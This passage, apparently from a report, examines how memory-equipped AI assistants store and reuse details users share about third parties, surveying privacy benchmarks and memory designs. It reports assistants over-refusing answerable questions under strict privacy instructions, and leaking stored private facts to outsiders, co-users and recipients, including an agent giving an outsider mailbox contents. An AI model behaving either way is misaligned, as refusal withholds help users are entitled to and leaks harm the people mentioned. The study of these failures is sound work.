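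The labels that Zhan and colleagues tested worked better than the "unverified" tag, probably because they governed what the assistant could do with a claim, while the tag only described it. The models they tested were also newer. For Priya's record, a useful label might let the assistant use Maya's view to help Maya prepare for a conversation, but not state it as fact in an email to human resources. Nobody has tested such a label on claims about other people.

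Another option is to keep the original words and link each summary to them. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers from short summaries when they are enough and otherwise looks up the linked conversation. On a test of long conversations, it answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 87.3% when it always consulted the originals and 75.5% with summaries alone. It used 54% less input text than always consulting the originals did. But it recognised only about 72% of the cases where a summary wasn't enough. In Priya's case, the summary might look sufficient, because nothing in "is blocking her promotion" suggests that anything is missing.

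Each of these remedies stores more information about other people. Even the one-sentence record has to include Maya's reason, which could mean storing information about Tom, and the original conversation contains even more. For a passing grievance, the extra detail isn't justified, because "user is worried about her promotion" would be enough for most later requests. The fuller record makes sense when Maya is preparing a formal complaint and will need to know what she saw and when.

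Provenance also can't show whether Maya is right. In Kwon's access tests, the errors disappeared when models could check the memory against a reliable company directory, but no directory lists managers' motives. The assistant can at least ask Maya whether she still thinks so, and what she is basing it on, before it puts the claim into anything other people will read. Even a legal right to correction would change little here, because it is true that Maya made the claim.

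## When a remembered detail about someone comes up again

A record about Daniel or Priya can stay in Maya's account for months without affecting anyone. Once the assistant uses it, the effect depends largely on who receives the result. The detail may go back to Maya, who supplied it, or to someone else who uses her account or can see her screen. It may also reach an outsider the assistant is writing to, or Daniel or Priya themselves. Sometimes the assistant doesn't reveal the detail to anyone and only uses it to shape its advice.

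Most experiments on this use facts about the user. A model might reveal a brother's diagnosis more or less readily than the user's own, so the results may not hold for Daniel.

### The user who supplied it

A reminder of something the user told the assistant can be unwelcome, even though it reveals no secret. Hindustan Times describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah whose chatbot had information about his wife and three children. After the couple separated, he mentioned it so that the chatbot would leave her out of a travel plan. The chatbot then kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a frustrating day at work, it connected that to the divorce too. He eventually started using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life.

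This resembles a failure that Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) call cross-domain leakage in *PersistBench*, in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. They gave 18 models short lists of invented memories followed by a question, and another model judged the answers. In 200 cases, some of the memories were irrelevant to the question. The median model inappropriately used an irrelevant memory in 53% of these cases, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

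Ordinary users probably see this less often, because the researchers searched for combinations that would make models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. The benchmark fits Del Rosario's complaint well, since the memories were about the user and the answers went back to the user, but it doesn't measure how often a model would bring up a brother's illness where it isn't relevant.

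An assistant that linked every family worry to Daniel's bipolar disorder might lead Maya to think of him mainly as a patient. That could leave Daniel worse off, even though only Maya saw the assistant's replies.

Del Rosario wouldn't have wanted the chatbot to forget everything either. His mother died two years ago, and he says the chatbot is sometimes the only thing that gets the full picture of his life. He also likes that it takes his children's car seats into account on a road trip.

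Using a remembered detail and mentioning it are different choices. Suppose a woman whose father died in spring asks in June for ideas for a family weekend. An assistant that has forgotten may suggest a Father's Day lunch. One that remembers can leave the lunch out without explaining why. If she asks for help with a speech in his memory, it should use what she has said about him.

Estrangement is harder because it can end. A man may tell his assistant that he and his sister no longer speak, then make up with her a year later without telling the assistant. If he then asks for help with a wedding guest list, the assistant could ask whether he wants to include her. The question might hurt him, but leaving her out because of an old record would be worse.

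One of the disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to explain why whenever it brought up something from an earlier conversation. These explanations would have helped Del Rosario spot irrelevant uses of the divorce, though hearing one every time could become tiresome.

### Someone who shares the account or screen

Suppose Maya's mother borrows her laptop during the visit home and asks the assistant for holiday ideas. The messages come from Maya's account, so the assistant assumes she is Maya, and it might recommend somewhere quiet and give Daniel's bipolar disorder as the reason. Maya's mother would learn his secret without looking for it. Priya could similarly learn of Maya's suspicion if Maya shared her screen in a meeting.

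Some people routinely share accounts, although OpenAI's terms prohibit it. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared paid AI accounts, mostly for ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people. One interviewee knew of ten people using the same account. Sharers relied mostly on unspoken rules, which they interpreted differently, and they changed what they typed because others might read it. They also had trouble checking whether others followed the rules, because checking could mean opening chats they weren't supposed to read. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and surveyed only people who share accounts, so the study doesn't show how common sharing is.

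A house rule against reading other people's chats offers little protection when the assistant has memory, because it can bring up a detail from one person's chat in another's. People who hold back because others may be reading also protect themselves first. A user might avoid typing about her own health but still ask freely about her brother's.

An assistant could instead recognise each person and keep a profile of them. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) tested such an arrangement in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*. They generated 40 conversations in which two invented people shared a virtual room with an AI agent. Each person's profile listed eight facts, four of which came up in the conversation. At 120 points, one person asked the agent about the other, for example what she liked to do in her free time.

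When the model Qwen3.6 had only the asker's profile, 3.3% of its answers contained a fact about the other person that had not come up, presumably by chance. When it also had the other person's profile, 45.3% did. In one case, someone asked how a woman named Astrid preferred to spend her time, and the agent answered that she worked long hours on a farm and watched television, neither of which had come up.

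Without privacy instructions, Qwen3.6 disclosed an unspoken fact in 47.5% of its answers to 80 questions about such facts. Telling it to use only what people had said aloud reduced this to 24.4%. A stricter instruction, to treat each profile as confidential and to say it didn't know anything that hadn't been said aloud, reduced it to 8.8%. But this instruction also made the agent refuse 22 of 39 questions that it had earlier answered from facts the person had already mentioned in the room. In Maya's family, that would be like refusing to tell her mother when Daniel is arriving after he has told everyone.

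The leaked facts were about another person, which makes the study unusually relevant to Daniel. But they came from that person's own profile rather than from a relative's remarks, and many were harmless. The study tested the privacy instructions on only one fairly small model, and a stronger one might protect private facts with fewer needless refusals.

### An outsider the assistant writes to

When the assistant drafts a message to someone else, Maya may send it without rereading it, and some assistants can send messages themselves. If she asks for a note telling her aunt that Daniel can't host this year, the assistant may give his treatment as the reason. In a transfer request to human resources, it might write that Priya has blocked her promotion.

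*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested what models pass on in such messages. The researchers invented 10 users, each with about 147 stored facts and about 46 writing tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5 took on three attitudes to privacy in turn and judged which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share. The researchers counted only the facts for which its judgments were the same under all three. Each model wrote every message five times.

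Across all tasks and attempts, GPT-4o revealed 15% of the facts at least once to someone who shouldn't have received them, GPT-5 revealed 25%, and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69%. These are shares of facts, not of messages. One message told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. GPT-5's figure was 0.1% for a single attempt at one task and rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks. Memory is therefore worrying even if any one email is probably fine, because a user may ask for hundreds.

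More cautious instructions reduced GPT-5's leaks but also made it leave out more of the facts that recipients needed. Even without those instructions, the models included only between 44% and 59% of these facts on average.

The facts in *CIMemories*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, come from the user's own profile. Some also involve other people, because the invented life events include infidelity, divorce and custody battles, and the recipients include a spouse and a former partner. But the published results include no separate rate for facts about other people, so nobody can estimate Daniel's risk from them.

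Jarin and colleagues also tried a real product, Gemini, which was the only one of their five assistants that sent emails on its own. In 31.9% of its test responses, Gemini sent an outside recipient a stored detail that the current chat hadn't mentioned. They assumed that a malicious or careless prompt had triggered the email, so the result shows that such leaks are possible, but not that they are common. The stored details were again the account holder's own.

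An email to a whole family is riskier than one to a single aunt, because the readers know different things. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that spoke for one worker in a group chat with colleagues and had private information about that worker. GPT-5.5 leaked some of it in 14% of cases when its instructions said that only one colleague would see the answer, and in 27% when the whole group would. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 10% to 23%, though one of the seven models did slightly better in groups. In both settings, the instructions identified who shouldn't receive the information. Daniel's family is similar, since he and Maya know about his diagnosis and their parents don't, but the secret would be Daniel's and the assistant would be speaking for someone else.

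People other than the user may also ask an assistant for information it holds. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent gave an outsider information from its owner's mailbox. The mailbox also contained a personal secret about another person.

### The mentioned person

Daniel may receive something the assistant wrote. If Maya asks for a birthday message and the assistant praises him in it for sticking with his treatment, he may be touched. He may also realise that she has told a company about the treatment. It isn't necessarily bad for him to find out, but a birthday message is a poor way to tell him.

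Priya's case is likely to be worse for Maya. A draft reply to her manager that refers to "past difficulties over my promotion" would reveal a suspicion Maya never meant to voice. If the suspicion is wrong, Priya would also have to answer an accusation that nobody had openly made.

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure. A user tells a colleague in private that he plans to resign, then asks his assistant to write an email to his manager about future goals. The assistant finds the earlier chat and says in the email that he has accepted a job elsewhere.

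One experiment used 48 simulated users, each with private chats, purchases and other documents, and specified whom each user had told each secret. Five models answered messages in the user's name while another model, playing an acquaintance, tried to draw out a secret over up to ten rounds. On average, the five models revealed a complete secret to someone not entitled to it in 15.8% of conversations. The rate fell to 5.1% when they were instructed to protect secrets, although one model, Kimi-K2, leaked more under direct questioning with the instruction than without it.

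The assistants also kept secrets from people who were allowed to know them, in 36% of the relevant conversations without the instruction and, perhaps surprisingly, 28% with it. The models recognised nearly every secret when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed them short pieces of conversation and asked whether they contained one, but they didn't reliably act on that knowledge.

The secrets are the user's own, and the user has shared them with chosen people. In the running example, the user is planning a surprise party for a partner, Alex, so the secret is partly about Alex and is meant to be kept from him. But in the printed examples, the person asking about it is a friend. The results are therefore better evidence of how an assistant protects a secret from an acquaintance than of what it would write to Daniel or Priya directly.

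### When nobody sees the detail

A remembered detail can affect an answer without appearing in it. Hindustan Times gives the example of someone who mentions money worries in passing and weeks later gets career advice that favours higher-paying jobs, with no sign of why. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the paper that memory definitely affects results but that nobody really knows by how much.

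Details about other people may do more damage this way, because the person affected is unlikely to see the answer. Suppose Maya asks whether to lend Daniel money for a car, and the assistant advises her not to because it associates bipolar disorder with overspending. Daniel doesn't get the loan, and neither of them learns that his diagnosis played a part. If Maya asks whether to move to another team, the record about Priya could make the assistant more likely to suggest leaving a manager who was on Maya's side.

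In another 200 *PersistBench* cases, the user asked a question that called for a neutral answer, and memory contained a relevant belief or trait of the user's. The median model deferred to it inappropriately in about 97% of these cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing in 59%. The memories covered matters such as work, politics and identity, so we can only guess that Maya's opinion of Priya would have a similar effect.

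A model can also fill gaps in its information about one person with facts about another. If Maya asks what would help Daniel relax, she may get advice that suits her rather than him. In the virtual-room study, when Qwen3.6 had only the asker's profile, about 30% of its answers about the other person used the asker's facts. Pulipaka and colleagues saw a related failure, in which models applied a user's traits to someone else in a similar situation.

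A reader can infer a remembered detail from a reply that never states it. If an assistant booking a hotel asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, for example, a reader might guess that the user has diabetes. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants reply to routine requests with a sensitive fact about the user in memory. A second model then tried to guess the fact from only the request and the reply. With a privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never stated the fact, but the second model still had it among its top three guesses in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively, after subtracting the rate of correct guesses when memory held no sensitive fact. Each case allowed five replies, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

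These models are recent, and the tasks didn't require the extra requests. The facts were about users, but a hotel booking for Daniel could reveal details about him in the same way. This can happen in a single reply, without combining harmless remarks from many conversations.

### A rule for bringing things up

Under one simple rule, an assistant could use a detail about someone else only when the task needs it and everyone who will receive the result already knows it. The rule would have to cover what readers could infer as well as what the text states, or it wouldn't apply to the hotel booking.

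| Request | Does the task need the detail? | Do the readers know it? | Under the rule | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday menu for Maya to cook for Leo | Yes, his allergy | Yes | Use it | Yes |
| Help with Del Rosario's work schedule | No, the divorce is beside the point | Yes | Leave it out | Yes |
| An anniversary speech for Maya's parents | No, Daniel's diagnosis isn't needed | No | Leave it out | Yes |
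| A reply to Priya's comments on a report | No, Maya's suspicion isn't needed | No | Leave it out | Yes |
| An order to a caterer for Leo's party | Yes, his allergy | No | Leave it out | No, Leo could be seriously hurt |

The caterer's order is a serious failure, because the reason to tell the caterer is that the caterer doesn't know. The rule would fail in the same way if Daniel were in hospital and Maya asked for help listing his medication for a doctor who had never met him. A rule based on what people already know protects secrets well, but it also blocks much ordinary, useful sharing of information.

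One solution is an exception for a new reader who needs the detail for the same reason the person shared it. This covers Leo's caterer. Daniel presumably told Maya about his illness for support, and he would probably want a doctor treating him to know, but he might not want his employer's doctor to know. The exception relies on a guess about what he wants, so the assistant should ask Maya whether to include the detail before writing to anyone new. She may guess wrong too, but she knows Daniel and can ask him.

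The assistant would also need to know who knows what, and a record can easily leave this out, as Maya's profile did. It is safer to assume that an outsider doesn't know, though the assistant will then sometimes ask a needless question. That is less of a problem than the refusals in the virtual-room study, because Maya can answer the question and continue with her email.

Even the first half of the rule is hard to apply. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing the model only those memories that closely matched the question. With their strictest setting, cross-domain leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories cut leakage only to 31%, but raised these failures only from 19% to 27%. Access labels and other engineering controls might work better for deciding who may see a detail. It also helps if the user tells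 the assistant not to mention something, though unlike deletion, this leaves the record in place.

The rule also allows the assistant to use Daniel's diagnosis without saying so when Maya asks about lending him money, since Maya knows about it and the assistant may judge it relevant. The assistant should instead tell her that the diagnosis is affecting its advice, because she might reply that Daniel has never overspent.

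## Ways to store less about other people

An assistant that never stored Daniel's diagnosis can't put it in an email to his family, even if it misjudges what to mention. A memory system has several chances to keep less about him between Maya's message and a later answer, but few systems make much use of them. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on assistants with lasting memory, most systems apply a fixed extraction policy and keep whatever stands out or compresses well. Some deliberately collect facts about relationships. The extraction prompt in *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory design for long-running assistants, lists "who is related to whom" as information to extract and includes "Grandma gave Caroline a necklace" as an example record.

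### Rewriting a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield alongside their audit. Before a message reaches ChatGPT, the tool warns the user about personal details that ChatGPT might remember and suggests a more general wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

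The researchers tested the tool on about 36 real queries that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. One version was trained on five users' data, and another worked from ten examples in its prompt. GPT-4o judged that the rewritten query revealed less about the user in 94.4% of cases with the trained version and in 100% with the prompted one. Two of the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers and found them still useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively. But the answers also changed little when the researchers left out the earlier conversation, so these queries probably didn't depend much on personal details. Answers could lose more of their usefulness for someone like Maya, who needs advice about one particular brother.

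The tool could protect Daniel as a side effect. If Maya asked how a family can plan a calm visit when someone has bipolar disorder, the memory system would have nothing to store about him. But the test measured only how closely a query was tied to the user. A rewrite that began "My friend needs to quit cannabis" might score well, even though it would shift a private detail from the user to someone else.

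Rewriting also removes details that people want an assistant to remember, so Maya would have to mention Leo's allergy every time. The rewriting models that Dash and colleagues used have 20 to 32 billion parameters, which is too large for many phones. If a server rewrites Maya's message instead, it has to receive the original.

### Detecting that a remark is about someone else

If Maya sends her message unchanged, the memory system has to work out whom each remark is about. Software that searches for names will miss people whom users mention in other ways, such as "my mother." For most users, that phrase identifies exactly one person, and anyone who knows whose account it is can tell who she is. "My manager" is nearly as precise. A language model can instead label the subject of each sentence, though it may still mistake a character in a story for a real person.

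A system can also attribute information in pasted text to the wrong person. Jarin and colleagues point out that users can disclose personal information unintentionally when they share documents or copy emails. If Maya pastes an email from Priya, "I" in that email means Priya. A system that takes "I" to mean the user could store Priya's sick leave as Maya's, and later safeguards for other people would not apply to it.

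A remark can also have several subjects. "Bipolar disorder runs in my family" gives information about Maya, Daniel and at least one of their parents. A subject field therefore has to allow more than one person, as well as "unknown".

### Deciding what to write down

Once the system has identified the subject, it can keep the remark, shorten it or drop it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, explains that how strictly to filter depends on what the assistant is for. A medical assistant must not miss a drug allergy, though a casual chat assistant can. ChatGPT and its rivals serve both purposes, sometimes in the same conversation, so one level of strictness won't suit everything Maya types.

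A better filter would judge each detail by what could happen if the assistant forgot it. Leo's allergy is worth keeping because forgetting it could put him in hospital. If the assistant forgets Maya's suspicion about Priya, Maya only has to type a sentence again. The filter would need to be given, or to infer, who each detail is about, which designers can easily overlook. The survey, for example, recommends tagging each record with its time, source, task and confidence, but doesn't include a tag for the person the record describes.

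*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes anonymising a summary as the system writes it from instructing the assistant not to state personal attributes. Anonymising filters what goes into the store, while the instruction changes what the assistant says and so affects memory only through what users reveal in reply. A company could do both, but only the filter helps if someone reads the store. But the filter leaves the original chat untouched, and it checks each remark separately, so it would miss Nora's pregnancy.

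### Asking the user

The system could leave the decision to Maya by asking, "Should I remember that Leo is allergic to nuts?" *Always-On Agents* describes Memory Sandbox, a design that goes further by turning memories into visual objects that the user can edit, delete or share.

People soon click through questions without reading them if they appear too often, but Garimella's counts suggest that questions about other people might be rare enough to avoid this. Products that store more than ChatGPT did at the time would have to ask more questions, perhaps in one batch at the end of a conversation.

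The wording also needs care, because a box that reads "Remember that Daniel has bipolar disorder?" could reveal the secret to someone looking at Maya's screen. Maya may not answer as Daniel would, so asking her mainly prevents records that neither of them would want.

### Replacing names with roles

A memory system can write "user's friend" for Leo and "a relative" for Daniel, perhaps keeping a list of real names elsewhere. A search for "Daniel" would then find nothing, and a stranger who obtained the records without Maya's name would learn less. But Daniel was hiding his diagnosis from his family, and his parents would still recognise him. If Maya has only one brother, "user's brother" identifies him to anyone in the family.

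Vaguer roles protect people better but make the record less useful. If the assistant has stored only "a friend with a nut allergy", it can't tell whether that friend is Leo when Maya asks for a menu for him. It could leave nuts out of every friend's dinner or ask Maya whether Leo is the one with the allergy. Asking is safer than guessing but gives up most of the convenience of memory.

A code such as "Friend 3" lets the assistant keep facts about Leo together, but anyone who works out that Friend 3 is Leo can then link everything under that code to him. The review of personal agents recommends testing whether masking information as it is saved leaves such links between records. Changing the code each time would break the links, and secrets leaked less often when Yang and colleagues tested this. But it would also stop the assistant from combining Leo's allergy with his dislike of fish. Role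 labels therefore mainly help against strangers, and this doesn't settle whether they take a record outside data protection law.

### Storing what the user needs instead of the fact

For Daniel, the system could store "plan quiet breaks during family visits" and leave out his diagnosis. This works when many facts could explain the same need. Plenty of people like quiet breaks, so the record reveals little. A more specific record could still let readers of the assistant's messages infer the diagnosis, which is the problem Huang and colleagues measured.

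For Leo, the same technique could be dangerous. If the assistant stores "prefers food without nuts", it might treat a medical need as a matter of taste and suggest a cake that may contain traces of nuts. The record has to include his allergy, or at least a strict rule against nuts, from which most readers would infer the allergy anyway.

A stored need can also become out of date. If an assistant remembers only that Daniel finds big family evenings hard, it has no illness to check on, and it may keep suggesting that Maya leave him out of parties long after he has recovered. If it had stored the diagnosis and a date, it could ask how he is now.

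### Keeping exact values in a separate store

SP-Mem, a system from August 2026, keeps private details but locks up their exact values. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, describe how it works:

1. The system looks for private values in each message, such as an email address or a diagnosis.
2. It writes a disguised version into the memory that the assistant normally searches. Depending on the value, it substitutes another name, masks everything except the ending, turns a number into a range, or uses a more general term.
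3. It puts the exact value in a protected store, with a key that links the two.
4. When a later task needs the exact value, the system asks the user's permission before fetching it.

The test of SP-Mem used 100 invented users, each with 21 past conversations and 54 new questions. Four language models answered the questions using SP-Mem, one of three other memory systems (Zep, Mem0 and MemOS) or the full history. On questions that needed only the user's preferences, 0.33% of answers with SP-Mem contained an exact private value, compared with 16% with the full history. When users had refused permission, the figure with SP-Mem was a little over 1%. SP-Mem never asked for permission needlessly, but it failed to ask in roughly one in ten tasks where it should have.

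When users allowed private information or the task didn't need it, GPT-4.1 rated SP-Mem's answers at least as good as those of the other memory systems in 77% to 96% of comparisons. SP-Mem did less well against answers based on the full history, matching or beating them on completing the task in 45% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model, but it used less than a third as much text.

These results concern users' own details, and the user gives the permission. SP-Mem's detector found 99.2% of the private values in the test, but it looks for 37 types of information about the user. Its relationships category contains only marital status and number of children. It might recognise Daniel's diagnosis as a diagnosis, but the test doesn't show whether it would record that the diagnosis is Daniel's.

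The main privacy score also counts only exact values, so an answer that replaced "bipolar disorder" with "a mental health condition" would pass, although Daniel's parents would learn most of what he was keeping from them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that general terms can still help someone identify a person. A separate store therefore suits details such as a phone number or the address of Maya's cousin, where revealing the exact value does the harm. The searchable memory could include a note that the address must be kept secret, while the address itself stays in the separate store.

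A gentler form of separation keeps all the records but groups them under headings, such as health, employment and family. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models on PersistBench in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. When the system could add its own headings, spillover of memories from one part of life into another fell by 8.8 percentage points on average. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Passing on only closely matching memories, which Pulipaka and colleagues had also tried, cut spillover from 56.2% to 24.4% but raised those failures to 71.3%. Headings look like an easy improvement for Del Rosario, whose chatbot kept connecting his work to his divorce. They would do little for Daniel, whose diagnosis belongs under "family", the same heading as the request for an anniversary speech.

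### Keeping records on the device or encrypting them

*MEMOIR*'s ethics statement recommends encryption for assistants with long-term memory, along with limits on access, retention and the amount of data. If the company holds the encryption key, encryption protects the records from someone who steals a disk but not from staff with access or from a court order. If only Maya holds the key, the company can't read the records while they are in storage.

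Storing the records on Maya's phone has a similar effect. But in both cases, the model needs readable text to answer her. If the model runs on the company's servers, her phone has to send it the relevant records, and the company can read them unless the servers use hardware that prevents it. If the model runs on her phone, the records don't have to be sent.

These methods address Daniel's complaint that Maya told a company about his illness, but they don't change what her assistant does with the record. An assistant that runs entirely on her phone can still put his diagnosis in an email to the family, and her mother could still come across it if she borrowed the phone. For the woman recording her partner's violence, storing the record on a phone he can unlock may be worse than storing it on a remote server.

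### Labelling who may receive a record

Each record can have a label that specifies who may learn its contents. The simplest label names an owner. *AIM* (2026), a framework for assistants that serve several users, puts medical details and other personal information in a private memory that belongs to a specific user. A shared memory belongs to whoever created it. If Maya's family used such an assistant, Daniel's diagnosis would presumably be Maya's private memory, because she supplied it. This would keep the diagnosis from their parents but give Daniel no control over the record.

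*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) restricts the use of a record based on who is present. When the assistant records something, it labels the record with everyone in that conversation. The record may enter the model's input later only if everyone then present was also in the original conversation (*V* ⊆ *A*, where *V* is the set of people present now and *A* is the recorded audience). The user belongs to every audience. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public information.

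Suppose Maya and Daniel discuss his treatment in a chat with her assistant. Later the assistant joins a family chat that includes their parents. Because the parents weren't in the earlier chat, the record stays out of the model's input, so the model can't reveal it however anyone asks. Maya can let more people see a particular record, but only by explicitly choosing to.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 invented conversation histories. Two versions of the system assembled 200,000 inputs for a model, and none contained a forbidden record. Ordinary retrieval, which ignores who is present, put at least one into 82% of its inputs. The rule guarantees that no forbidden records get through, provided that the system identifies people correctly. On this test, it also didn't make permitted evidence harder to find. Both versions found 97.2% of that evidence among their top five results, compared with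 67.4% for ordinary retrieval, where similar facts about other people took up some of the places. Searching everything and then removing the forbidden records did just as well as Liu's rule.

Summaries are harder to label. If the assistant combines several records, Liu's system can label the result only with the audience they all share. In an earlier paper, *Authorization Before Context* (2026), Liu found that some summaries mix facts meant for different audiences without showing where each fact came from. The system then had to withhold the whole summary from everyone except the owner. The single profile that ChatGPT keeps rewriting would presumably have the same problem.

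Maya was alone when she typed her remark about Daniel, so only she is in its audience. If she privately asks for a draft email to her parents, she is still the only person present, so the rule lets the record into the model's input, and the draft can reveal it. The rule is too strict about Leo's allergy. If the assistant writes to the caterer itself, it can't mention the allergy until Maya grants permission, because the caterer wasn't in the original chat. Liu also leaves out norms about discussing what everyone present already knows, such as whether to raise Daniel's illness at dinner.

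*EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the user set the boundaries. Maya would sort her contacts into levels of trust, separate her work from her private life, and decide which kinds of information each group may learn. A model then adds exceptions to individual records. It allows people who took part in an event to hear about it, and it blocks anyone the user has explicitly agreed to keep it from. A block overrides any permission. If Maya typed that Daniel doesn't want their parents to know, EP-Mem could turn his wish into a rule about the record, which none of the other tested systems would do.

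Sun and colleagues tested it on ten invented lives, each covering between seven and 18 months in Chinese social settings, with 752 labelled facts in all:

| Test | Simple instructions | EP-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right about who may learn something, 50 questions | 22% with the full history, 30% with only the relevant conversations | 68% |
| Answers that revealed at least one fact to the wrong person, 94 answers | 73.8% | 18.0% |

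When another AI agent adapted EP-Mem's instructions to each user's habits, the share of exactly right judgements rose to 82%, and the share of leaking answers fell to 13.6%. The researchers gave EP-Mem the relevant conversations in these tests because ordinary memory search couldn't find them reliably, so a complete system might do worse. On two invented users from CIMemories, EP-Mem's violation rate was still 46.5%, compared with 99% or more for prompts alone. A plain filter had a lower rate, 31.8%, but it passed on only 35.7% of the facts that recipients needed, while EP-Mem passed on 59.2%.

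Sun and colleagues use Petronio's theory to argue that only the user should define these relationships and permissions. The theory hardly supports this for Daniel's secret, because Daniel sets the terms on which Maya co-owns it.

### Setting an expiry date

The system can give a record an expiry date and delete it then unless the user renews it. Daniel's record could expire after the visit, and Priya's after the promotion round. Leo's allergy may last for life, and losing the record the day before his birthday dinner would be dangerous, so the assistant should keep it and occasionally check with Maya that it is still correct.

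Expiry fails if the assistant has already copied the information elsewhere. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a test in which agents saved conclusions based on a record that was no longer valid. When the researchers wrote the agent's notes straight into the store, the store kept the conclusion as a current record in all 356 runs. A filter for invalid records had previously stopped every unsafe action, but it no longer stopped them all because nothing marked the new note as invalid. When Graphiti, a real memory product, processed the notes in its usual way, it kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as out of date.

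Anything the assistant derives from a record should expire no later than the record does. Otherwise, in Maya's account, the record of Daniel's diagnosis might expire in June while a note from March, "Keep visits short because of Daniel's illness," remains.

Some designs also make sensitive records more likely to persist. *MEMOIR* raises the importance of memories that appear in successful tasks, which its ethics statement warns could bring up sensitive memories more often. If Daniel's diagnosis helped with one visit, the assistant might rely on it for many others. Discarding records by a general rule may not solve this. The review of personal agents describes a simulation of several such rules in which privacy did not differ significantly, although cost and usefulness did.

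### Maya's records, rewritten

Combining these techniques gives records like the following:

| Field | From the remark about Daniel | From the remark about Priya | From the remark about Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | "Plan quiet breaks during family visits." | "User is worried about her promotion." | "Leo is allergic to nuts. Keep them out of his food." |
| Subject | A relative | The user | Leo, a friend |
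| Source | User, while planning a visit | User, in her self-assessment | User, while planning a dinner |
| Certainty | User is sure it helps | User's own feeling | User is sure; severity unknown |
| Audience | User only | User only | User, and anyone preparing his food |
| Expiry | End of the visit | End of this promotion round | None; check once a year |

The record about Priya no longer mentions her, though a formal complaint would still need the fuller version, with Maya's reason and her "I think". Leo's record keeps his name and his allergy because it would be useless without them.

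Daniel's record loses the most. Suppose Maya writes in August that he has barely slept for three days and is full of plans. For someone with bipolar disorder, this can be an early sign of mania, but an assistant with only the rewritten record might just suggest that he drink less coffee. To get better advice, Maya would have to mention the diagnosis again, and she might not realize that it matters. She has a much better reason to keep the diagnosis in the record if she helps her brother manage his illness than if she sees him twice a year.

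The new record also omits that Daniel's parents don't know. Adding "never show to parents" to the audience field would restore the warning, but anyone who read the record would then learn that he has something to hide. "User only" is safer because it could apply to anything.

The extra fields are also information about people. Chen and colleagues warn that tying details more firmly to individuals can increase how much identifying data a system keeps. For a passing remark, storing nothing will often be better than storing a carefully labelled record.

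### Whom the tested systems protect

| System | Who sets the limits | What the test counted | Protection for someone like Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution Shield | The user, by accepting a rewrite | Whether a query was tied to the user | A side effect when the rewrite leaves him out |
| SP-Mem | The user, by giving permission | Exact values from the user's own data | Untested |
| EP-Mem | The user, through settings and exceptions | Facts that reached the wrong contact | Some, if the user passes on his wishes |
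| Audience-Bound Persistent Memory | The list of people present, which the user can widen | Forbidden records in the model's input | Good in group chats, none in the user's private drafts |

Attribution Shield and SP-Mem mainly protect the user, and any benefit to other people is incidental. The two systems that label audiences come closer to protecting Daniel because they control who learns a piece of information, no matter whom it is about. None of the four restricts Maya's own access to a record about him or what she does with it.

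In the wider literature, too, researchers have proposed more than they have tested. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks in their review. Researchers had only proposed responses to another 70, and Chen and colleagues found no response to the remaining 16. These figures cover every way an assistant can involve other people, so they don't show how often researchers have addressed risks to people whom users mention. Fixed retention periods were among the ideas not yet tested.

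### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of these techniques would use conversations in which the sensitive details belong to someone other than the user. It would include unnamed relatives, pasted emails and fictional characters. It would also need to weight mistakes by the harm they could cause, because wrongly dropping a person's allergy could kill them, and a plain average would count that the same as any other mistake.

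The test should also measure what a close relative could learn from the memory. Daniel's mother would know at once whom "user's brother" meant, even though a stranger may learn nothing from it. Researchers could give a model the facts that a close relative already has, then test what else it can infer from the stored records and several months of the assistant's answers. Comparing its guesses with those of a model that has neither the records nor the answers would show how much the memory revealed.

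Testing usefulness requires a similar comparison between assistants with the reduced records, the full records and no memory. If the reduced records help no more than having no memory, there is no reason to keep them. Chen and colleagues add that evaluations should measure how much identifying information the labels create, how well a system represents doubt about who a detail is about, and whether the people involved can inspect or correct it.

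None of the four tests involved asking the people mentioned what they would accept. Researchers could recruit pairs of siblings or friends, let one person in each pair talk to an assistant, and ask both separately which of the resulting records it should keep. If the two mostly agreed, leaving the choice to the user would be much easier to defend.

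## Deleting what an assistant remembers about someone

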